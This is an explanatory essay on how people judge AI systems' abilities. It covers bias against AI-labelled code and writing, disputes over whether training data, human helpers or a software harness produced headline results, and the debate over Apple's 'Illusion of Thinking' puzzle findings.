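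Something similar may be true of technical writing. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025), judges ranked AI-generated comments on code above comments by human reviewers, though the paper concedes that the judges may have been rewarding smoother prose rather than better insight. Porter and Machery's readers may also have liked the AI poems because they were easier to follow. Blind comparisons remove prejudice about the source, but people can still misjudge the quality of the work.

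### Code and the person who submitted it

In 2025 *Harvard Business Review* reported an experiment by Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu at a large technology company. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) gives the figures. The researchers showed 1,026 engineers identical Python code and said that a man or a woman had written it, with or without AI. The engineers then rated the author's competence on an 11-point scale.

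| Ratings compared | Drop in the author's competence rating when AI had helped |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.62 (from 6.80 to 6.18) |
| Male authors | 0.41 |
| Female authors | 0.83 |
| Reviewers who had not adopted AI | 0.90 |
| Reviewers who had adopted AI | No significant change |
| Men who had not adopted AI, rating women | 1.79 |

The overall drop is about 9%, or 0.31 standard deviations, but the rating of the code hardly changed. The averages with and without AI were within 0.12 points of each other, a difference chance could easily explain.

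LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) reported that engineers rated the code itself 9% worse, but 9% was the drop in their rating of the author's competence. In HR Reporter's *Competence penalty*, Gai says that men who used AI kept the same rating, but the published averages show a drop for them too, about half the size of the drop for women. The study found almost no discount on AI-assisted work itself, since the engineers rated the code about the same even though they thought less of a colleague who had used AI.

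Reviewers who had adopted AI themselves applied no penalty, and only 41% of the company's engineers had tried its AI tool after a year. So the penalty might disappear where everyone uses AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft, where 97.8% of participants used AI to write code. The 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained bugs that earlier researchers had planted. The message above each piece ended by stating either that AI had assisted or that no AI had been used. The displayed author was either a Level 1 engineer, the most junior grade, or a much more senior Principal Engineer.

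The AI statement had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or of the author. On a standardised scale of competence, the estimate was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.06). The penalty that Gai and her co-authors found would have been about −0.28 on this scale. Job title did affect ratings, and the same code got lower marks for quality, readability and security when a junior engineer's name was on it. Bias against junior engineers may therefore be a bigger concern in code review than bias against work labelled as AI-made.

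The null result isn't quite as strong as the interval suggests. The title stayed on screen in a header, while the AI statement was one sentence of ordinary text, and the researchers did not check whether each participant noticed the statement. If only half did, an average effect of −0.13 would mean −0.26 among those who noticed, which is nearly as large as the earlier penalty. Participants who left written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases with the AI statement and 7 of 236 without it, so at least some had read it. Microsoft's engineers may also be unusually comfortable with AI coding tools, since the company sells them.

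A second experiment adds evidence that the label has little effect on reviewers' decisions. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code change labelled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but more complex code led reviewers to accept more incorrect changes.

Engineers judge AI code much more harshly in surveys than in these experiments. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written mainly by people or mainly by AI. About 65% had less initial trust in the AI ones, and 61% required more evidence before approving them. The share who would block approval while some doubt remained was 19.4% for the human-written pull requests and 43.9% for the AI-written ones. These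 answers are compatible with the experiments, because respondents were thinking of whole pull requests they see at work, which differ in quality as well as in label. Respondents also knew they were comparing people with AI, which could have led them to report a difference.

Some of the disagreement might arise because the surveyed engineers were asked about code that AI had mostly written, while the Microsoft statement described AI as an assistant. In a 2020 experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted fewer changes labelled as the work of a machine acting alone. Rahman and colleagues note that the effect was small and that the supposed author was an automated repair tool that predated today's language models.

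AI reviewers make the same distinction. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested several language models and found that saying AI had helped with a paper's writing, code or research did not significantly change any model's rating. Naming AI as the *author* lowered every model's rating, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points. Language models have no human identity to protect, so this penalty can arise without that motive, though the models may have absorbed the attitude from text that people wrote.

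Disclosing AI assistance can still do harm, however. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing, and again found a drop in trust in the person who disclosed AI use, even when the AI had only proofread. According to Butler and colleagues, the drop was smaller among people who liked technology but did not disappear.

### Taking advice from an algorithm

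Older research examines whether people will *rely* on a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose between a statistical forecasting model and a human forecaster, and paid them according to the accuracy of their choice. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. This algorithm aversion cost participants money, so it is hard to defend as a matter of taste.

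Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. When people estimated a number or forecast a song's popularity, they moved their answer further towards advice they believed came from an algorithm than towards advice they believed came from other people. The preference was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Professional forecasters relied on the advice less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

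The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst's turned against the model mainly after seeing it fail. The kind of task also matters. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies, Qin and colleagues (2025) concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans *and* think the task does not require attention to what is unique about a person. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer a human. By this account, people should be fairly willing to let AI search code for flaws and much less willing to let it act as their therapist.

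Dietvorst's result is the more worrying one for public demonstrations. Anyone who uses an AI system will see it make mistakes, some of them silly, and may then give too little weight to a record that is better than a person's. But one error can be good evidence. If a system invents a function that doesn't exist, a reviewer learns that it can make errors a competent engineer rarely makes, and it makes sense to check for that error next time. It is a mistake, though, to let one error outweigh a long record of measured accuracy.

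### When the label is real information

Suppose a reviewer inspects some code and her inspection suggests a quality of $s$. She knows that inspection misses things, so she also considers the average quality $m$ of work with the same label. If $w$, between 0 and 1, is how much she should trust her own inspection, a sensible rating is

$$r = w\,s + (1-w)\,m$$

For identical code, the justified gap between the two labels is therefore

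$$(1-w)\,(m_{\text{human}} - m_{\text{AI}})$$

Suppose the code looks like a 7, human code averages 6, AI code averages 5, and $w$ is 0.7. The reviewer should rate it 6.7 if it is labelled human and 6.4 if it is labelled AI, a 0.3-point discount that involves no bias. If her tests could reveal everything about the code, $w$ would be 1 and the gap should vanish. The gap should also shrink as AI code improves, and reverse if AI code becomes better than human code.

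This makes the experimental results look odd. Hidden flaws are common in code and can be expensive, so there is a fairly strong reason to rate code lower when it is labelled as AI-made, yet the experiments find little or no effect on its ratings. Experiments do repeatedly find a penalty for short stories, even though a reader who has finished a story has seen all of it and can learn little more about the text from a label. Most of the penalty for writing is therefore either prejudice or a preference for human authors. An experiment on enjoyment can't easily separate the two, because there is no correct amount to enjoy a story.

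Equally good code is much weaker evidence of its author's competence when AI helped write it. Suppose a strong engineer working alone would produce a given piece of code 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. The strong engineer is then three times as likely as the weak one to produce it. With AI help the figures might be 90% and 75%, which would make the strong engineer only 1.2 times as likely. Reif (2024) calls this problem attributional ambiguity, meaning that observers can't tell how much effort and ability went into a result because AI reduces how much of each it requires. Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, defended the engineers on these grounds in LeadDev, saying that he would think more of a colleague who found an elegant proof unaided than of one who got it from a model.

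His argument explains some of the competence penalty, but it doesn't explain well why the drop was twice as large for women as for men when the code and the statement about AI were the same. Reviewers credited women who used AI with 35% of the work and men with 40%, but adjusting for this did not remove the difference in competence ratings. The split between adopters and non-adopters is harder to interpret, because people who use AI may know better what it can do, or people who trust it too much may be the ones who use it. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told LeadDev that engineers can have legitimate reasons to avoid a tool, such as rare but serious mistakes.

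A label can also give reviewers information about accountability. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI pull request, against 14.6% for a human one. A reviewer who believes the code is correct, but hesitates to merge it because nobody understands it well enough to fix it later, isn't discounting the code.

Ratings alone can't separate bias from good judgement; the experimenters must also know which work is correct. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* used proposed changes already known to be correct or incorrect, and counted wrongful rejections separately from wrongful acceptances. Reviewers might, for example, reject 20% of correct changes and 60% of incorrect ones under a human label. If an AI label moved these figures to 20% and 75%, it would have made reviewers more careful.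 If it moved them to 35% and 60%, reviewers would be rejecting more correct changes without catching more incorrect ones. A rise in both figures would suggest general suspicion, which helps only if enough AI changes are wrong.

A smaller experiment suggests that labelling code as AI-made can help people check and repair it. Tang and colleagues (2024) gave 28 students code from a language model to check and repair, and told only some of them that a model had written it. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the students who were told put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better at the task.

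## Crediting the result to training data, human helpers or surrounding software

Participants in those studies were told who had made the work, but with real demonstrations people often argue about exactly that. Critics say that the model only predicts words, that it copied the answer, that people did the difficult part, or that the software around the model did. Each objection has been right about some demonstrations and wrong about others. The obvious way to check all but the first is to remove whatever supposedly did the work and see whether the model still gets the result.

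### "It only predicts words"

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that nothing could learn what words mean in this way. By *form* they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. By *meaning* they mean a relation between form and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Text contains expressions but no intents, so a system that learns only from text gets no examples of how the two match, however much text it is trained on.

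They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus is superb at statistics but has never seen anything on land. It taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out, because similar messages used to get that reply. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help her.

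This argument combines a claim about meaning, that such a system has no access to what words refer to, with a prediction that it will therefore fail at certain tasks. Bender and Koller tried two such tasks on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and it failed. One of its five answers to the bear problem began with punching the bear. Asked to continue "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. Bender and Koller concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

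The objection was right about GPT-2, but in the same year OpenAI reported that its immediate successor, GPT-3, added two-digit numbers without error after seeing some worked examples. GPT-3 had also learned only by predicting text.

The claim about meaning survived because its defenders can say that addition doesn't require meaning. Bender and Koller had prepared a similar reply for translation. They granted that a system trained on unpaired texts in two languages might one day translate as well as one trained on paired texts, which would seem to contradict them. In that case, they wrote, accurate translation might not require understanding after all. That reply is consistent, and they deserve credit for writing it down beforehand. But a claim compatible with such a success rules out very little behaviour, so a security engineer can accept it completely and still expect the model to find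 the bug.

The argument also applies only to systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They concede that a model could get partial access to this meaning from unit tests, which are small programs that check whether another program gives the right output. Developers now routinely train coding models by running the code they write and rewarding code that passes its tests, so these models receive some of the evidence that the octopus lacked.

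Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined this position's slogan when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot". They meant that it stitches together pieces of language according to how often they go together, without reference to meaning. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) still thinks that today's chatbots, while more complex than ELIZA, only manipulate linguistic form. She adds that people infer "capabilities" from finite sets of test questions, and that these claims are unsupported without a theory of how the system answers correctly more often than chance.

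She is right that a good score on a set of puzzles doesn't establish a general ability to reason. But we don't usually demand a theory before we accept that something works. Doctors gave people aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain why it relieved pain. They had no good way to predict when it would fail or do harm, and we have the same problem with language models.

Psychologists can put the disagreement more usefully by distinguishing what a system knows (its competence) from what it does on a particular occasion (its performance). People who know a language perfectly well stumble over their words when tired. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone applied this distinction mostly to machines that recognise images. He warned that a machine and a person may behave differently, even when they know the same things, because they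 work under different constraints. A fair comparison has to make those constraints similar.

In 2024, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two kinds of anthropocentric bias in how people judge language models. Some people treat every failure as proof that the model lacks the ability, even though the instructions may have been confusing or the model may have had no room to write out intermediate steps. Others dismiss a success because the model didn't reach it the way a person would. People who say "it only predicts words" are often showing this second bias. The phrase describes what developers trained the model to produce but gives almost no information about the computation that produces it, just as knowing that a mathematician types a proof one symbol at a time tells us almost nothing about how they worked it out.

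### Memorised answers and shortcuts

How a system gets its answers does matter when it helps us predict where the system will fail. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been reacting to small movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number. A model can similarly rely on a cue that happens to accompany the right answers, which researchers call shortcut learning. Contamination is a separate problem, in which the training data contains the test problems or their answers and the model can reproduce them.

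The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* describes a case from 2019 in which people were completely right to suspect a shortcut. BERT, a language model from Google, scored 77% on a test of understanding arguments, where guessing gives 50% and the best earlier system had reached 71%. Each question gave a claim, a reason for it and two assumptions, and the solver had to pick the assumption that made the argument work. For example, "people can choose not to use Google" supports the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly only if other search engines don't redirect to Google.

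Niven and Kao didn't believe the score, though they had obtained it themselves. They showed BERT only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, which should have made the task impossible. BERT still scored 71%, because words such as "not" were more common in one kind of answer than in the other. When Niven and Kao added a negated version of each question, so that these words no longer helped predict the answer, BERT fell to chance. They wrote that their own result should be discarded.

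A model can use cues in the wording of a question as a shortcut even if no answers leaked into its training data. New questions in the same style can contain the same cues, so a test for contamination can miss the shortcut. To catch it, testers have to change the question, such as by removing information needed to answer it, shuffling the words, or adding an irrelevant sentence.

Contamination is easier to measure, at least in principle. Suppose a model has memorised a share $c$ of some old problems, and solves the rest at the same rate as it solves new ones. If its scores on old and new problems are $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$, then

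$$s_{\text{old}} = c + (1-c)\,s_{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{new}}}{1 - s_{\text{new}}}$$

If old and new problems are equally hard, a model that scores 80% on the old ones and 50% on the new ones has memorised 60% of the old ones and solved half of the rest. A critic who suspected memorisation would be right, but the model still solves half the problems it has never seen. It is difficult to guarantee that the two sets are equally hard.

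To test a model on problems it hasn't seen, testers can keep the problems unpublished, though testing a company's model sends them to the company's servers. Testers can also use problems that appeared after the developer collected the training data, which works for one generation of models if the model can't search the web. A third option is to use problems that nobody has solved, since they have no answers to leak. This seems safest, but testers have to know that the problems are in fact unsolved.

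In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this a misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers.

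The critics were right that GPT-5 had solved none of the ten problems, but people who concluded that the whole episode was worthless went too far. GPT-5 had usefully found papers that the person who keeps the list had missed, and an announcement about literature search would have been accurate.

Epoch AI's September 2026 run, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of Bloom's 68 conjectures, is much harder to explain away. A forgotten paper containing a solution could still turn up, so someone has to search the literature after every success. But even if the model had drawn on such a paper, it would still have had to turn it into a formal proof. These two solutions are far better evidence of mathematical ability than the ten announced in 2025, so the drop in announced solutions doesn't show that AI got worse at mathematics.

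Some critics reply that even a new proof only recombines known methods. Science News' *Have we entered a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery?* reports a related view from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks pushing the boundaries of science requires thinking outside the box. For a language model, the box is the text it learned from. This is a good reason to doubt current systems will come up with something like special relativity, but it has little bearing on whether they can prove an open conjecture, because most proofs by mathematicians also recombine known methods.

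### "People did the real work"

The Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine built in 1770, beat opponents across Europe with a human player hidden in its cabinet. Bender lists modern examples of hidden human work, including self-driving cars that workers in Mexico operated remotely when needed, and Amazon's shops without checkouts, whose payment system she describes as handled by workers in India. Amazon has disputed this and says that people reviewed only a small minority of visits.

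Bender also counts everyone who wrote or labelled the training data, and quotes her own slogan, "AI is always people". It helps to ask whether those people have to work again for each new result. The labellers finished before the product went on sale, whereas a remote operator has to be there every time. Whether the developer paid and credited the labellers fairly is a serious matter, but it doesn't change what the product can do. A buyer who doesn't know about a remote operator, however, will be wrong about both the product's ability and its price.

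The dispute over an enzyme system in September 2026 is less clear-cut. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, was first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA. Claude had found another repeating pattern, next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic named the system ART.

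According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. A group of 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed the repeats and filed a report, and human scientists then analysed and tested the finding. Anthropic says the same search can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

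Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, in large viruses that infect bacteria. His group had identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but had not published. He had used Claude throughout, and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the systems.

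Three complaints are mixed together here, and the evidence for each is quite different.

One objection, which is well supported, is that the discovery wasn't new. Reporters examined messages and figures documenting Mestre's research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he and others had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years. Anthropic's claim was narrower than the headlines. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that the company acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claimed only the array of repeats and an additional protein as new. But if Claude found the repeats without help from Mestre's work, Mestre's earlier discovery doesn't make Claude any less capable of finding such things. An unpublished discovery is a rather good test, since specialists know the answer but it isn't in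 the literature.

Mestre also raised the possibility that his unpublished work had reached the model, though he said he couldn't demonstrate it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre was struck that Claude had retrieved data from the same 2022 experiment that his group had analysed, though he allowed that "coincidences happen". That experiment recorded the RNA of a microbe infected by these viruses, so anyone checking whether the repeats were active might well have looked for it. The overlap would be fairly likely with or without a leak, so it is weak evidence of one.

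The last complaint is that people steered the search. Mestre told CNN, whose report Scripps News carried, that he now considers this the more plausible explanation. Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes and supplied five examples, and they have not described their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and the lead author once worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. He thinks AI agents are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because Claude received a broad direction and had to identify what was interesting on its own.

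Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the prompts, the five examples and the agents' logs. If the examples were close relatives of the ART enzymes, the scientists had pointed the agents at roughly the right place. It would be a stronger test if another group repeated the search with different examples, or with a prompt written by someone who isn't an expert on these enzymes. Until then, it seems fair to credit Claude with noticing an interesting pattern in an area that experts had chosen. The finding's value is limited, whoever made it, because according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, nobody has yet established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes.

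Human guidance does not explain Epoch AI's two scored Erdős solutions. People posed those conjectures and wrote them in formal language, but in a benchmark run with a single attempt, no mathematician can look at a failed proof and suggest a better direction.

### "The harness did it"

On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive test, and ARC Prize used games that it doesn't publish.

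With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window (compaction). The reasoning effort in the table is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The dollar figures are the cost of each run, rounded to the nearest thousand.

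| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

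The harness matters. Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort. Critics were therefore right to object to the most widely shared comparison, which set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning this.

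With the same Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the difference can't be due to the harness. The objection is therefore wrong if it claims that the model isn't really any better.

There is no single correct way to divide the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9% between the model and the harness, because the split depends on which one changes first. If the model changes first, it accounts for 55 points and the harness for 37. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retained reasoning and compaction had tripled Sol's scores. If the harness changed first and the same tripling applied to the 7.8%, Sol would reach about 23% with the adapter, so the harness would account for only 16 points and the model for 76. These figures are rough, because OpenAI may have used different games, but they show that the harness adds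 far more points to a strong model than to a weak one.

The adapter lets the model keep its own train of thought between moves, which people do automatically, and contains no information about the games. By Firestone's standard, testing with the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with humans, who didn't have to forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize still considers the Standard harness the right way to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it.

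A harness could also raise the score by brute force, trying moves until something works, but this would show up as many wasted actions. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need substantially more actions than people, even in games it could solve. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a milestone but did not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It had said when it released the test that a perfect score would not prove that.

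In another trial, ARC Prize gave Astra a harness that let it write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how guards would move. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

Strands Agents reports an even larger effect from its own harness. It says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The higher score is a vendor's figure for its own product. It would also mean less if the games were among those ARC Prize has made public, because engineers can play those games and adjust the harness to suit them. Running the same harness, unchanged, on games the engineers have never seen would show how much of the gain is general.

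Whether to judge the model or the whole system depends on the decision. A company choosing between two models should compare them in the same harness, and repeat the comparison in more than one, since the model that does better in a bare harness may not do better in the harness the company will use. A company buying a tool to look for software flaws should judge the complete system, including what it costs to run and how much staff time it takes. A maintainer who receives a correct vulnerability report must make the same repair whether the model or the harness deserves the credit.

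## Citing old failures as present limits

Niven and Kao were right that BERT had learned a shortcut, and their result still holds for BERT. But citing it today as a fact about language models in general would be a mistake, unless someone had found the same shortcut in current models. Bowman calls this kind of mistake underclaiming, which means stating or implying that current systems can do less than the evidence shows.

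The final version of his paper came out in May 2022, so all his examples predate ChatGPT. They come from research on natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language, and they show how researchers once misjudged their own systems, but not how common the error is now.

### A 2017 failure that outlived its models

SQuAD tests how well a program answers questions about a passage. In 2017 Jia and Liang wrote a simple algorithm that added distracting text to the passages. The added text fooled many of the best programs but not people. Bowman collected the scores, out of 100, of that year's best system and two later ones.

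| System | Year | Original SQuAD | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years, the gap to a perfect score roughly halved, from 61 points to 31 on one altered set and from 50 to 23 on the other. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and other widely read papers did much the same.

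Bowman knew of no results on these sets for systems newer than 2019, so he couldn't say the weakness had disappeared. XLNet still lost 20 points on the first altered set and 12 on the second. A researcher writing in 2020 could fairly have said the attack still worked, but less well than before.

He also randomly sampled ten language model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which dates from autumn 2018. The choice of model could matter a great deal. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

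Researchers can study an old model without underclaiming. Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time and that reproducing an earlier finding often requires an older model. But a literature review can mislead readers if it compares the successes of this year's systems with the weaknesses of systems from three years ago. The old weaknesses can look so severe that the new successes seem hard to believe.

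### Stretched arguments and tests made of failures

Some researchers underclaimed by stretching an argument, not by citing an old experiment. Bender and Koller argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Bowman finds this convincing under some definitions of "meaning", but the argument doesn't predict how well such a system will do on text-only tasks. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) cited the argument to motivate a new training technique, although their model would still learn only from text. If the argument is correct, their technique can't fix the problem the argument describes, so any benefit must come from fixing a different problem.

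Test sets can also make a model look worse than it is. In adversarial collection, people write questions while interacting with a model, and the test keeps the ones that the model gets wrong. The model then scores zero on the test by construction, whether it fails on 40% of all possible questions or on one in a million. For a second model $B$, tested on questions that model $A$ failed, the expected score is

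$$\text{score of } B = 1 - P(B \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong})$$

Suppose model $A$ answers 99% of all questions correctly, and model $B$ fails on 80% of the questions that $A$ fails on but on no others. $B$ then answers 99.2% of all questions correctly, but scores only about 20% on a test made up of questions $A$ fails on. The low score shows that the two models make similar mistakes, but it is almost no evidence of how often they make them.

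The same method could give a careful person a score of zero. Many questions about language have no single right answer, so anyone will sometimes disagree with the majority, and a test could consist entirely of questions where that person does. Bowman still thinks these test sets are useful for finding weaknesses, but he objects to papers that quote the scores without saying how the questions were chosen. One paper used results on such a set to claim that language models ignore negation.

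### Harm, remedies and motives

Bowman thinks researchers' attempts to discourage companies from using harmful AI systems by emphasising what the systems can't do are likely to backfire. An employer whose software screens job applications can see that it does what the employer wants. If a researcher says the software doesn't understand language, the employer has little reason to listen when the same researcher says, correctly, that it is biased. Understating what AI can do also leaves people unprepared for more capable systems, including any that might be catastrophically dangerous. Both arguments are plausible, though Bowman doesn't give a case in which a company ignored a warning for this reason.

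He proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He proposes no matching rule for successes, because developers try to preserve what worked in the last generation and remove what didn't. If developers fixed half of the remaining known failures in each new generation, one in eight would be left after three generations, while most of the successes would still hold.

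He also wants better benchmarks and tools that make it easy to repeat an old analysis on a new model. He concedes that extreme scepticism about good scores is rational, because impressive scores have so often led to disappointment.

Bowman presents underclaiming mainly as an overreaction to hype. One reply is that ordinary academic incentives explain it better. Researchers who propose a method want existing methods to look weak, and survey writers copy old descriptions without checking the dates. Several of Bowman's own examples fit this explanation. Jang and Lukasiewicz described a limit of language models to introduce an improvement to them, which suggests they weren't trying to counter hype. If incentives are the main cause, telling researchers that they have become too cautious won't help much. It would help more if reviewers asked which model had failed.

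### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a failure in then-current reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested these models on four puzzles of adjustable size and used a simulator to check every move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, $N$ actors and their $N$ agents cross a river in a boat that holds $k$ people, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

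Shojaee and her co-authors mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles but did worse on medium ones. On large puzzles, both kinds had accuracy of about zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made no real difference. The researchers suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

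Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. He pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that $N$ pairs can cross in a boat that holds $k$ people only if $k \ge 4$ or $N \le 2k - 1$. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, but Apple had tested puzzles with six or more and counted every answer to them as a failure.

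This objection was correct, and the revised paper leaves those puzzles out. But Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models already failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made an illegal move after about four.

Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of room to write the answer. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, so 13 disks can't fit within the 64,000-token limit. The revised paper stops at 12. But the models were already failing at around eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen's first version put the limit at six or seven disks because he assumed that models write out the whole list again after each move. He corrected this after commenters told him that models don't do that.

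He then argued that the models choose to stop early, and quoted output in which one model gave the length of the answer as its reason for stopping. This may explain some failures, but Apple's researchers found that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Stopping early to save space doesn't explain an illegal move at that point.

Accumulated errors are a less dramatic explanation for part of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $2^n - 1$ moves right with probability $p^{2^n - 1}$.

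| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Below 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% |

A small error rate per move is enough to produce a sudden collapse, even if that rate is the same with ten disks as with five. Cutting the rate by a factor of ten moves the collapse by only about three disks. So the collapse alone is weak evidence of a fundamental barrier.

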